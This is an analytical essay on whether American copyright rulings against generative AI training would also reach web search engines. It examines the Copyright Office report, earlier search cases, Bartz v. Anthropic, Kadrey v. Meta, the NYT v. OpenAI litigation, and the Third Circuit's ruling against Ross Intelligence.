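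The bargain, in which sites allow crawling in return for visitors, does explain what owners will tolerate. It clearly covers the keyword index. It probably covers the trained ranking model too, since a site that wants visitors benefits when a search for "bridge shut" finds its page about a closed bridge, although few owners were likely thinking of machine learning when they allowed crawling. It covers the AI answer only to the extent that people click on the links.

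### The Copyright Office's sliding scale

The Copyright Office accepts the search engine decisions but reads them narrowly. It says that copying works to provide information about them can be transformative if the service does not provide substitutes for them. It places AI training on a scale from most to least transformative. Models for research, or for closed systems whose tasks cannot replace the originals, such as content moderation, are at one end. An image model further trained on a popular animated series to draw its characters is at the other. Training a model on sound recordings to produce new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", but training the same model to remove distortion could be more so.

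A ranking model for the general web seems to belong near content moderation, because it judges text and nobody reads its scores instead of a newspaper. But the tool built by Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up, suggests that not every such model is safe. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, notes that the tool was not generative and that it competed fairly directly with Westlaw, whose summaries Ross had used for training. Madigan (2026) reports in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that an appeals court rejected Ross's fair use defence in September. The trained ranking model is the hard case because it looks fairly safe when it sends readers to the pages it learned from, but much less so when it helps a company replace a rival's search service.

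The Copyright Office's position on piracy is less of a problem for search engines than the one authors proposed in the Mosaic case. The Office thinks knowingly using a dataset of pirated works should weigh against fair use but not settle the question. It is not obvious that a search engine knowingly uses such a dataset when it comes across a stolen photograph while crawling.

EFF thinks the Copyright Office's report "bungles" fair use, mainly because it confuses training with what people later do with a model. EFF wants courts to ask whether the model itself is a new creation with its own purpose, and to ignore whether some uses might reduce demand for the works it was trained on. This would help AI developers but is risky for search, because if a court judged training in isolation and ruled against it, ranking models would have no separate defence. The Copyright Office's approach is safer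 for search because it considers how people use the finished model.

Public Knowledge's *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI* criticises "serious missteps" in the report's analysis but calls its main conclusions generally correct.

The report's official standing remains uncertain. The Copyright Office released it on 9 May 2025 as a "pre-publication version" and promised a final one soon, with no substantive changes expected. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025), the release came the day after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress and the day before it reportedly fired Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Why the Copyright Office's “pre-publication” Report is flawed* (2025) quickly suggested that the report might never become official.

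A court order later allowed Perlmutter to stay, and on 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to suspend it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026) wrote afterwards that the report could now be formally published, so there was still no final version more than a year after the draft. A published report might be more persuasive to judges, but it would not bind them.

### Drafting a narrower rule

An intermediate view is that limits on training pose little threat to search unless they are badly drafted. Legislators could write rules on the output of generative models, on uses that compete with the copied works, or on payment, without restricting analytical copying.

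The Copyright Office supplies much of the reasoning for this view, although it does not want a new statute yet. It says that models for analysis or research are unlikely to replace the works they trained on, but that commercial use of "vast troves" of works to produce competing expressive content goes beyond established fair use. A law based on this distinction would exempt the keyword index and most ranking models but cover AI answers that substitute for the page. The drafters would have to define competition. A test based on competition between texts would not cover Ross, while one based on competition between businesses might cover a new search engine that trained on an older one's results.

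Bruni identifies a wider harm, "value extraction", in which AI systems may take expressive value from works without replenishing the incentive to create more, even if no output replaces any particular work. Bruni offers this as an analysis of fair use, not as a draft law. A law based on it would need careful wording, because search engines also make money from other people's writing. Their best defence is that they send readers back to that writing, and a statute could recognise this by exempting services whose main output is links to the works they copied.

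A payment requirement threatens search less than a ban because the copying stays legal. *Consent and Compensation* (2024), by the law professors Frank Pasquale and Haochen Sun, proposes a levy on AI providers to compensate copyright owners whose work they use without a licence, and a simpler way for owners to opt out. The Copyright Office would rather let voluntary licensing develop. Where that fails for particular kinds of work, it would consider extended collective licensing, in which an authorised organisation negotiates for a whole sector but individual owners can still make their own deals.

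Neither scheme would force a search engine to close. But lawmakers would have to specify whether a levy on "AI providers" applies to companies that only rank pages. An exemption for models that do not generate text would cover Google's RankEmbed, though Google would still owe the levy on the model that writes its AI answers.

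## American court rulings on search engines and on generative AI training

American courts approved the copying behind several search services between 2003 and 2015. A ruling against AI training would endanger those decisions only if its reasoning applied equally to search, so the courts' reasons matter as well as the outcomes.

The appeals courts that matter most here are the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, and the Second Circuit, which covers New York. Judges outside those regions don't have to follow their rulings.

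### Image search

Arriba Soft ran an early image search engine. Its crawler copied full-size images from websites, its software made low-resolution thumbnails from them, and the company then deleted the full-size copies. Leslie Kelly, who photographed the American West, found 35 of his pictures in the index and sued.

In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the search engine Arriba made fair use of Kelly's photographs by showing them as thumbnails. Kelly's photographs were art, while Arriba's thumbnails helped people find images. The thumbnails blurred when enlarged, so people were unlikely to use them in place of the photographs, and some searchers might go on to Kelly's own site. Arriba had copied each photograph whole, but the court did not count this against Arriba, because searchers need to see the whole picture to recognise it. Arriba also let users open the full-size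 photographs in a frame on its own page. The court first ruled that this infringed copyright, then withdrew that part of its decision on procedural grounds, so its fair use ruling covers only the thumbnails.

*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), which was mainly about Google, was a harder case. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models. Other websites pirated them, and Google indexed those sites and showed thumbnails of the photographs in its results. Perfect 10 also had a market in reduced-size pictures for mobile phones, which Google's thumbnails resembled, and the trial judge thought the thumbnails were probably not fair use. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. It held that a search engine turns a picture into a pointer to a source of information, and it found no evidence that anyone had put Google's thumbnails on a phone. Google kept its fair use defence even though the pictures came from pirate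 sites. When users clicked a thumbnail, their browsers fetched the full-size picture from the other website, and the court held that Google did not display the full-size pictures because it did not store them.

### Cached pages and implied licences

Google used to put a "Cached" link beside many search results, which let anyone read the full text of a page from a copy on Google's servers. Blake Field, a lawyer, posted 51 of his writings on a website whose robots.txt file allowed all crawlers. He knew that a "no-archive" tag in a page's code would prevent the cached link, and he deliberately left it out. After Google cached the pages, he sued for $50,000 per work, or $2.55 million in total.

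A federal trial judge in Nevada ruled for Google in *Field v. Google* (2006) on several grounds. One was an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from an owner's conduct when there is no agreement. Field knew that Google would cache his pages unless he added a tag telling it not to, so the judge treated his failure to add one as permission. The judge also found fair use, because a cached copy let people open a page when its site was down, see how the page had changed, and find their search terms, which Google highlighted. Google labelled it as a copy and linked to the live page.

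The decision supports search engines less than it appears to. It binds no other court, Field had more or less engineered the dispute, and he did not challenge the initial copy that Google's crawler made. It is also doubtful that the implied licence would help AI developers. An owner who left a page open to crawlers in 2015 could hardly have known that someone would train a chatbot on it, so a court would find it much harder to infer consent than the court in Field's case did.

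### Book search

University libraries let Google scan their books and received digital copies in return. Many of them pooled these copies in a shared collection called HathiTrust, which held more than 10 million works. Anyone could search the full text, but unless the copyright owner had agreed to more, the results gave only page numbers and the number of matches on each page. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit called the searchable database a "quintessentially transformative use". The plaintiffs argued that they had lost fees for licences to make books searchable, but the court refused to count that loss because searching a book does not replace reading it. The court also allowed the libraries to give whole books to people whose disabilities prevented them from reading print.

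Google's own service also showed snippets. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2013) ruled for Google, which had scanned more than 20 million books. The judge thought that copying whole books counted slightly against the company, but that its search results probably increased sales by leading readers to books and sellers. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit agreed with the result but was more cautious. It separately approved the searching, the snippets and the libraries' downloads, but said that the case tested the boundaries of fair use. It relied on Google's limits on snippets and on the security of its scans, since a leak could have damaged the market for the books.

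None of these five decisions settled whether an ordinary text index of the web is lawful. The book cases come closest. It would be odd to let Google scan 20 million printed books to index them but stop it from indexing pages that their owners put online for anyone to read.

### Search services that lost

Meltwater crawled news sites and charged companies for reports on articles that mentioned topics of interest to them. Each entry gave the headline, a link, the article's opening words and a passage around the search term. The Associated Press, a news agency, sued over 33 articles, and Meltwater's excerpts had reproduced between 4.5 and 61 per cent of each. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), Meltwater called itself a search engine, but Judge Denise Cote of the federal trial court in New York thought it was closer to a press-clipping service. Meltwater's rivals in that business paid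 the agency for licences. Subscribers clicked through to the articles about 0.08 per cent of the time, which suggests that most of them wanted only the excerpts.

Meltwater also argued that it had an implied licence because the news sites had not used robots.txt to keep it out. Cote rejected this argument because it would have forced copyright owners to opt out in advance or lose their rights. Her ruling is compatible with *Field*, because an owner who knows what a particular search engine will do may permit it by staying silent without permitting every other crawler.

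TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and turned the speech into searchable text. For $500 a month, a business could type in a word, find every broadcast that mentioned it, and watch, keep or share clips of up to ten minutes. Fox News challenged the clips but not the search function, and in *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018) the Second Circuit ruled in its favour. The judges accepted that the clips were somewhat transformative, because they saved clients from watching hours of television to find one remark. But customers were willing to pay for such clips, and TVEyes was taking money that Fox could have earned by licensing them.

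The services that won and those that lost made their indexes in much the same way, by copying whole works in bulk, but they delivered different things to users. A reader could not use a page number, a thumbnail or scattered snippets as a substitute for the work, whereas Meltwater's customers got the main point of the news story and TVEyes' customers got the broadcast. In the three-page web, a service that told people page 1 mentions the bridge would resemble HathiTrust, while one that sent the text of page 1 to the council's press office every morning for a fee would resemble Meltwater. American courts can therefore allow an index but rule against a product attached to it, which is roughly what copyright owners want them to do with generative AI.

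### Bartz v. Anthropic

On 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued an order in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*. Three authors had sued Anthropic over two collections of books. Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million copies from pirate libraries. It had later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It kept all the digital copies in a central library and selected books from it for training.

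Alsup held that the training was fair use and used the Google Books decision to help explain why. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models had memorised their books almost word for word. But Anthropic's software screened Claude's output, and the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached a user. Alsup compared this screening to Google's limits on snippets, which kept people from using the search tool to read the books. He wrote that it would have been a different case if Claude had given users the authors' text.

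He relied on the search cases again when he approved the scanning of purchased books. Making a book searchable does not change its creative content, and each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had paid for. This part of the order offers search companies some reassurance, although they rarely buy the web pages they index or destroy the originals.

Alsup rejected both of the authors' arguments about market harm. They argued that language models would produce an explosion of competing books. He replied that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same, and that copyright does not protect authors against competition. They also argued that they were losing fees for training licences. He assumed that a market for such licences could develop, but held that the law did not entitle authors to it.

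### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI developer, but his reasoning was much less helpful to the industry. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading at least 666 copies of their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama models.

Chhabria agreed that training was highly transformative. Meta's position was also better than Google's in how much of a book users could obtain. Google's users could see up to 16 per cent of a book in scattered pieces, whereas neither side's expert could make Llama produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text.

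But he rejected Meta's argument that its models, like Google's book index, only extracted information. Google's database was "content agnostic". It would have worked just as well on books full of gibberish, because anyone who searched for the gibberish would have found it. A language model needs good writing to write well, so Meta was using the authors' expression.

The gibberish test distinguishes a keyword index, which passes easily, from a trained ranking model, which fails because a model trained only on gibberish would never learn that "shut" and "closed" mean much the same. Failing the test would not make the ranking model illegal. Chhabria raised the point under the second fair use factor, the nature of the copied work, which he said matters little to the overall analysis. But the developer would lose the easiest comparison with Google Books.

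In the more important part of his ruling, he accepted the theory of market dilution, under which large numbers of new AI-written books count as harm even if none of them copies anything. He did not expect readers to give up Agatha Christie for such books, but thought they might prevent the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren was a poor one, because no teacher can enable one person to produce countless books with almost no effort.

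An author who wants to prove dilution has to compare the right two situations. Some AI-written books would exist even if developers had trained only on works that are out of copyright, so the harm that counts is the extra harm from copying protected ones:

Relevant loss = (sales with a model trained without copyrighted books) − (sales with a model trained on them)

Suppose a gardening guide would sell 1,000 copies a year without language models, 800 if a model were trained only on old books, and 700 if the model were trained on recent books as well. Copying the recent books would then account for only 100 of the 300 lost sales.

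The thirteen authors had no evidence that Llama could write such books, that the books would compete with theirs, or that sales would fall, and Meta's expert had found no discernible effect on sales after the release of Llama 3, so Meta won. Chhabria predicted that authors with better evidence would often win, but he did not need the theory to decide the case, so even judges in his own court can ignore it.

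Many critics reject Judge Chhabria's theory that AI-generated works can harm the market for the books used in training. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) objects that the Supreme Court has limited the relevant harm to market substitution. Chhabria had already answered that someone who buys an AI-written romance instead of a human-written one is substituting one for the other. EFF, quoted in Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* (2026), warns that the theory would give publishers a veto over any work that might compete with one of theirs. The disagreement is over whether a substitute must replace the author's protected expression or only a sale of the book. A new romance that copies none of that expression would clearly cause harm under the second view, but none that the law recognises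 under the first.

Chhabria tried to distinguish search tools from generative AI. He wrote that the earlier digital tools in cases such as Google Books and Perfect 10 could at most give people access to the original works, while a language model can generate millions of new ones. On that reasoning, a keyword index and a trained ranking model are both safe because neither generates new works.

The legal distinction between chatbots and search engines is weakest for news. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria expected that a model able to report current events accurately could greatly harm the market for print news, and part of that harm would come from supplying facts. The Second Circuit refused in 2015 to count sales that authors lost because a snippet supplied a fact. A court that counted such losses against a chatbot would need to explain why they should not also count against a search engine. The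 best explanation in *Kadrey* is the volume of text a model can produce.

### Pirated copies

The two judges disagreed most sharply about the pirate libraries. Alsup treated the downloading as a separate use from the training, because Anthropic wanted to keep every book forever for any purpose and never used some of them for training. Each pirated copy replaced a purchase, and he held that building the collection this way was not fair use. He doubted that piracy could be excused even if a developer trained on the books immediately and then deleted them, but he did not decide that question. Chhabria thought a court should judge a download by its ultimate purpose, so he treated Meta's downloads as part of its training. He gave the example of a researcher who downloads pirated books to write an article about pirate libraries, which he thought would almost certainly be fair use.

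Alsup distinguished the search cases. Arriba had deleted its full-size copies immediately. Google had scanned books that libraries lawfully held, and each scan had a definite use. In *Perfect 10*, Google had copied pirated pictures only because it was indexing the whole web, including pirate sites. An ordinary search engine that copies a pirated photograph while indexing the web is in the same position, so his ruling does not threaten it.

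His objection to collecting works for unspecified purposes could cause more trouble. The page store that Brin and Page described existed to supply the index. A company that kept its crawl in case the pages were useful for something else would need to justify each new use separately. Common Crawl is in that position. It has a good argument, since it fetches pages that are free to read and displaces no purchases, but no court had considered that argument in either case.

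Anthropic settled, so no appeals court will review Alsup's order. Bruni calls the settlement one of the largest in American copyright history, and press reports put it at $1.5 billion. According to Contreras (2026), nobody took an early appeal against the fair use ruling in *Kadrey*, and a trial on other issues was due to follow. One was whether Meta had uploaded books to other people while downloading them, which search engines do not do.

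### The government's filing and the cases still open

The copyright cases against OpenAI are in New York, where the Google Books and TVEyes decisions are binding. According to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), the government filed a brief there supporting OpenAI in September 2026. The brief was apparently the government's first in any AI training case, and it is only advisory.

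The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) relies heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google*. It justifies considering training separately from output by noting that the Second Circuit considered search, snippets and library downloads one at a time. It also cites the decision for the principle that copying whole works matters less than how much of them reaches the public. On this view, training cannot replace a newspaper article because training by itself reveals nothing to anyone.

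The Department also disputes Chhabria's dilution theory, using the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. It argues that if training and writing were a single use, she would have owed Hemingway money every time she published something. This is a good argument against the idea that learning from a writer creates a permanent debt, but it does not answer Chhabria's point about scale, because Didion could not produce books in the numbers an AI model can.

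Another problem with the brief is that it counts the benefits of a model's later outputs, such as the stories, songs and film scripts that people write with the model's help, but excludes the harm from those outputs. The Second Circuit approved Google's scanning largely because of the search tool that the scans made possible, so it did not fully separate copying from its results. If courts may consider the later benefits of a model, it is hard to see why they should ignore the harms.

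The brief is still reassuring for search engines because it treats the 2015 decision as sound law and asks the court to extend it. Judge Stein could decline to do so without casting doubt on the decision's treatment of search.

Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that The New York Times accuses the defendants of creating substitutes for its journalism. The Times also wants Judge Stein to apply Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent rather than the recent trial-court rulings. Search companies could learn more from this case than from either California ruling. About two-thirds of the training data for the first two Llama models came from Common Crawl, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* complained only about their books, so Judge Chhabria did not rule on crawled web pages.

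Stein had apparently not ruled on fair use by late November 2026. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the defendant's running account of the case, lists fair use memoranda from September and supporting briefs announced in October, but no decision. It also says that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this. In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, Cleary Gottlieb also expected potentially decisive motions during 2026 in cases against Google, Stability AI and NVIDIA. September's ruling against Ross was the first appellate decision on fair use in AI training, but the judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams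 (2026) still described the question as unsettled as of 5 November.

### Which rulings against training would reach search

A court that wanted to rule against generative training could choose among several reasons, with very different consequences for search:

| Reason for the ruling | Effect on the search decisions | Services exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives users protected text | None; *TVEyes* and *Meltwater* already work this way | AI answers |
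| The model floods the market with new competing works | None, if the court confines the rule to generated works | AI answers |
| The developer stockpiled pirated works that it could have bought | Little | Any service built on such a collection |
| Every source copy must be lawful | Contradicts *Perfect 10* | All three |
| The model learns from authors' expression | Leaves them standing, but narrows what they cover | Trained ranking models and AI answers |
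| Owners lose fees for training licences | Weakens *HathiTrust* and *Google* | Trained ranking models and AI answers; perhaps keyword indexes later |
| Copying whole works for a machine to analyse is not transformative | Contradicts *HathiTrust* and *Google* directly, and undermines *Kelly* and *Perfect 10* | All three |

The last reason would harm search engines the most, because judges approved each search engine's bulk copying based on how it used the copies. It is also among the least likely, since Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who disagreed about much else, both considered training highly transformative.

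Lost licence fees are a more realistic danger. Both California judges refused to count them, but the Second Circuit counted them in *TVEyes*, and copyright owners will cite that ruling. *TVEyes* differs because the service's customers were paying to watch Fox's programmes. If a court also counted fees for copying that the public never sees, website owners could start selling licences for indexing and cite those sales as evidence of a market. The *HathiTrust* court rejected a nearly identical argument.

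A ruling against learning from expression would be a subtler problem for search engines. Google could still cite the book cases to defend its keyword index, but to defend a model such as BERT it would have to rely on the fact that a ranking model publishes nothing and takes no readers from the authors it learned from. That is a good defence for general web search, though it did not help Westlaw's rival Ross.

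The Times has good reason to argue narrowly. The higher-court precedents it wants Stein to apply include the 2015 Google decision, which he cannot overrule. The Times's easiest argument is probably that ChatGPT, like TVEyes, gives its customers the news itself. If it won on that ground, search engines would remain under a rule that has applied to them in New York since 2018.

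## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: a search tool that lost on fair use

The first American appeals court to decide whether AI training was fair use ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a model to find relevant passages in judges' opinions. The model was a search tool and generated no text of its own, so the ruling suggests that limits on AI training can affect search.

### From headnote to search result

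Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service that publishes American judicial opinions. Copyright does not cover the opinions, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a case. Each headnote links to the passage it is based on. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, explains that the editors try to keep each one under 800 characters. They generally follow the court's wording, but add enough context for someone who hasn't read the opinion.

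Ross wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in ordinary language instead of guessing the right keywords. It already had about ten million opinions to search. It lacked examples showing a model what a good answer looked like, and after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, it bought them from a company called LegalEase Solutions. With an invented headnote, the process went like this:

1. Westlaw's headnote says, "A town that closes a bridge for safety need not compensate nearby shops for lost trade."
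2. A lawyer working for LegalEase turns it into a question: "Must a town compensate nearby shops for trade lost when it closes a bridge for safety?"
3. The lawyer adds four to six passages from judicial opinions and labels each one great, good, topical or irrelevant. Every memo needs at least one of each.
4. Ross converts the memo into a machine-readable format and trains its model on it, so that the model learns which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question.
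5. A customer later asks, "Can my client claim for sales lost while the bridge was shut?" The tool replies with passages from real opinions.

The customer never saw a headnote or a memo. LegalEase told its lawyers not to paste headnotes into the questions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Does Training an AI Model Using Copyrighted Works Infringe the Owner's Copyright* (2025), but many of the questions were very close to the headnotes.

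LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, which gave Ross between 100,000 and 150,000 labelled passages. The passage labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got both a convenient way of wording questions and the editors' judgement about which part of an opinion answered each question, which is what a ranking model needs to learn.

### How many headnotes Ross copied

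Ross put the share of headnotes at issue at 0.076 per cent of the more than 28 million on Westlaw. That comes to roughly

0.00076 × 28,000,000 = 21,280

which is plausible for 25,000 memos, if most but not all of the questions started from a headnote of their own. The trial court found infringement of only 2,243 headnotes, or about 0.008 per cent of the total.

The court's figure is smaller because it covers only the headnotes for which the evidence of copying was too clear to need a trial. Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the matching memo questions, while the questions differed significantly from the underlying opinions. The trial judge compared the texts himself and concluded that no reasonable juror could doubt that LegalEase had copied 2,243 of those headnotes. He made no such finding about the other 587 or the thousands outside the expert's list.

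The comparison is sensible because a question that follows the headnote but not the opinion almost certainly came from the headnote. The comparison also gives some protection to a competitor who writes questions from the opinions alone, since those questions should resemble the opinions more than the headnotes.

### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge temporarily sitting as a trial judge in the District of Delaware, ruled on the case twice. In 2023 he mostly refused to grant summary judgment, a decision without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* notes that he left it to a jury to decide whether copyright protected each headnote. He also left fair use largely to the jury. He thought the copying would be transformative if Ross had used the headnotes' language only to train its model to find judges' words, but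 not if Ross had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' drafting.

He then postponed the trial, studied the material again and decided that his first ruling "had not gone far enough". On 11 February 2025 he ruled for Thomson Reuters on fair use and on the 2,243 headnotes. He held that even a headnote quoting a judge word for word could be original, because an editor had chosen which words to take from a long opinion, much as a sculptor chooses what to cut from a block of marble.

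His fair use analysis was closer than the result suggests:

| Factor | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Thomson Reuters | Ross used the headnotes commercially to build a competing research tool |
| Nature of the work | Ross | Headnotes involve little creativity |
| Amount used | Ross | Ross's customers never saw a headnote |
| Effect on the market | Thomson Reuters | Ross meant to compete with Westlaw, and its copying could harm a market for legal training data |

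Ross's best argument was that its copying was intermediate, meaning it was only a step towards a product that did not contain the copied work. Courts had excused such copying in several software cases. For example, a programmer making a game for another company's console might have to copy the console maker's code to learn how the machine worked. Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that Bibas thought those cases did not help Ross because they were about computer code and because the copying in them was necessary to reach ideas that copyright does not protect. Ross had no such need, because anyone could read the law in the opinions themselves.

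A web search engine could argue that it has to copy a page to index it. It would be harder to argue that it has to train its ranking model on that page, since engineers could usually use other pages.

Bibas's reasoning about the market is more worrying for search engines. He thought it was enough that Ross's copying might affect a potential market for data to train legal AI, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. That argument does not require the two companies to be rivals, so the owner of almost any website could try it against a search engine.

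Bibas also wrote little about the precedents that matter most to search. He used the Google Books decision on the third factor, where it helped Ross because what counted was how much of the work the public could see. But Sag (2025) points out in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* that he did not engage with Google Books, *HathiTrust* or *iParadigms*, a case that allowed a plagiarism detector to store students' essays, when he considered whether the use itself was fair. This is a serious gap because those were the leading cases about machines that copy whole texts without giving them to readers. Bibas might still have ruled against Ross, since none of those services competed with the works it copied, but he would have had to give that reason. Without that explanation, a search company cannot tell how far he thought those cases still applied.

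### The appeal

The parties asked to appeal before the trial, and the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, agreed to consider whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use was fair. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, Ross framed the fair use question around its "internal use" of headnotes to train a search engine with "only non-infringing outputs". A web search company would describe its own ranking models in similar terms.

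Many outside groups filed briefs in the case. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (2025), Chamber of Progress and NetChoice supported Ross, as did the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), two library associations and the Internet Archive. Newer legal technology companies also supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

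Westlaw's biggest rival, LexisNexis, took Thomson Reuters's side. According to the Copyright Alliance's *Amicus Briefs in ‘Thomson Reuters v. Ross’ Case*, LexisNexis warned in its brief that publishers would stop writing headnotes if competitors could copy them freely, and that courts, small law practices and people without lawyers would suffer. The Copyright Alliance treats this support as evidence that copyright in headnotes does not create a monopoly. It shows that two companies can each afford to write their own headnotes, but not that a third could. LexisNexis also has a large collection of headnotes, so it has its own reason to want copyright to protect them.

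Thomson Reuters argued that Ross could have built its tool from the opinions it already had. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* reports that Thomson Reuters also accused Ross of acting in bad faith by getting the headnotes through LegalEase after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence. Its supporters argued that a model trained to do the same job as the original work should not count as transformative, even if the copying is called non-expressive or intermediate.

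At the hearing on 11 June 2026, Ross's lawyer began by arguing that the same court's April decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* required the judges to rule for Ross (Third Circuit, 2026, transcript). That case was about a website that posted technical standards adopted into building law. The judges were more interested in Westlaw's customers. *US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reports that they spent much of the hearing on whether Ross had built a substitute for Westlaw and whether its use was transformative. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes them as doubtful that a system with the same function as the original could qualify as fair use.

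All three judges on the panel ruled against Ross on 29 September. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and said the headnotes had a creative spark. In summing up, she said the use was not fair because Ross aimed to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

There was strong evidence that Ross competed with Westlaw. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two, its executives hoped customers would use Ross as a substitute, and some law firms did switch. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function, WestSearch Plus, on the headnotes. Ross was therefore using them for a purpose their owner already used them for, which makes it rather hard to argue that the purpose was new.

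Montgomery-Reeves stated that Ross's AI was not generative and only returned existing text. This limits what the court decided, but the limit is awkward for search engines because they also return existing text.

Because Ross did not dispute on appeal that it was responsible for LegalEase's copying, the court also left open whether a company that buys or downloads a training dataset is responsible for the copying done to compile it. A search company that trained a model on someone else's dataset could still argue that the compiler alone was responsible for that copying, but it would have to answer for its own copies.

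Ross got an extension until 3 November to ask for a rehearing (PayAuthors, *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026). It then urged the full court to take the case, arguing that the panel had "asked the wrong question" at every turn (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December. Ross now plans to petition the Supreme Court, according to Faisal's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026). Petitioners normally have 90 days from the refusal, which would give Ross until 2 March 2027. The Court accepts only a small fraction of such petitions. If it turns Ross down, the Third Circuit's ruling will stand, but that would not mean the justices agreed with it.

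### Two readings of the decision

Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the court got merger wrong and did "a disservice to fair use". Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways. There may not be many short, accurate ways to say that a town need not compensate shops when it closes a bridge, and if Westlaw owns one of them, a competitor has fewer left to use.

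The merger objection has some force for statements of law, and it matters to anyone who publishes legal information. It matters less to web search, because most web pages contain plenty of text that their authors could easily have worded differently. The complaint about fair use, however, could apply to search engines.

The Copyright Alliance welcomes the ruling, and Madigan says on its website that generative AI companies should be worried by it. Some features of the case support him. Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw Headnotes to Train AI Legal Search Competitor* pointed out in 2025 that Bibas ruled against Ross even though headnotes are about as close to unprotected as a copyrighted text can be, the copying was purely intermediate, and the output contained no copyrighted material. Novels and newspaper articles have stronger protection than headnotes, and chatbots sometimes repeat text from novels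 and articles.

Generative AI companies have a better argument about purpose than Ross did, because a general chatbot has many uses, while Ross's tool had only one, which was the same as Westlaw's. The Third Circuit's reasoning would hurt a chatbot developer most where its product competes with the works it was trained on, such as when it gives people the day's news. Law360 reports that lawyers expect parties in the pending AI cases to test the reach of that reasoning almost immediately.

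Both groups have an interest in making the ruling sound broad, because Authors Alliance wants a higher court to correct it and the Copyright Alliance wants other courts to follow it. So does Ross's lawyer, who says the ruling exposes AI developers to severe liability. The reasons Montgomery-Reeves gave in her summary are narrower than any of them suggest.

### What it means for a web search engine

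Thomson Reuters sued over the examples Ross used to train its model to select judicial opinions, not over the indexing of those opinions, which nobody owned. The ruling therefore gives website owners little to use against a keyword index. It also does not conflict with *Kelly*, *Perfect 10* or the book search cases, which approved copying that helped people find the copied works, because Ross copied headnotes to help people find judicial opinions.

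The ranking model is more exposed to copyright claims. Before this case, a search company could hope to defend its model by arguing only that the model published nothing. It can no longer rely on that argument alone, at least in the three states where the Third Circuit's decisions bind trial judges. One of them is Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, so a copyright owner who likes the ruling will often be able to sue in a court that must follow it.

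A general web search engine should still win most such cases. Suppose a search company trained its ranking model on a newspaper's report that the council had closed the bridge. The newspaper wrote the report to tell people the news, while the company used it to train the model, among other things, to treat "shut" and "closed" as near-synonyms. The newspaper is unlikely to lose subscribers because of this, and it may gain readers when people can find its article more easily. Montgomery-Reeves relied on direct competition and a similar purpose, and neither is present here.

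The company's position is weaker against sites that are also search services. A large search engine also helps people look for flights, jobs and restaurants, and it crawls specialist sites that do the same. If it trained its restaurant rankings on a review site's hand-written categories and summaries, the review site could make much the same complaint as Westlaw. The search company could avoid this fairly easily by leaving that site out of its training data while still indexing it.

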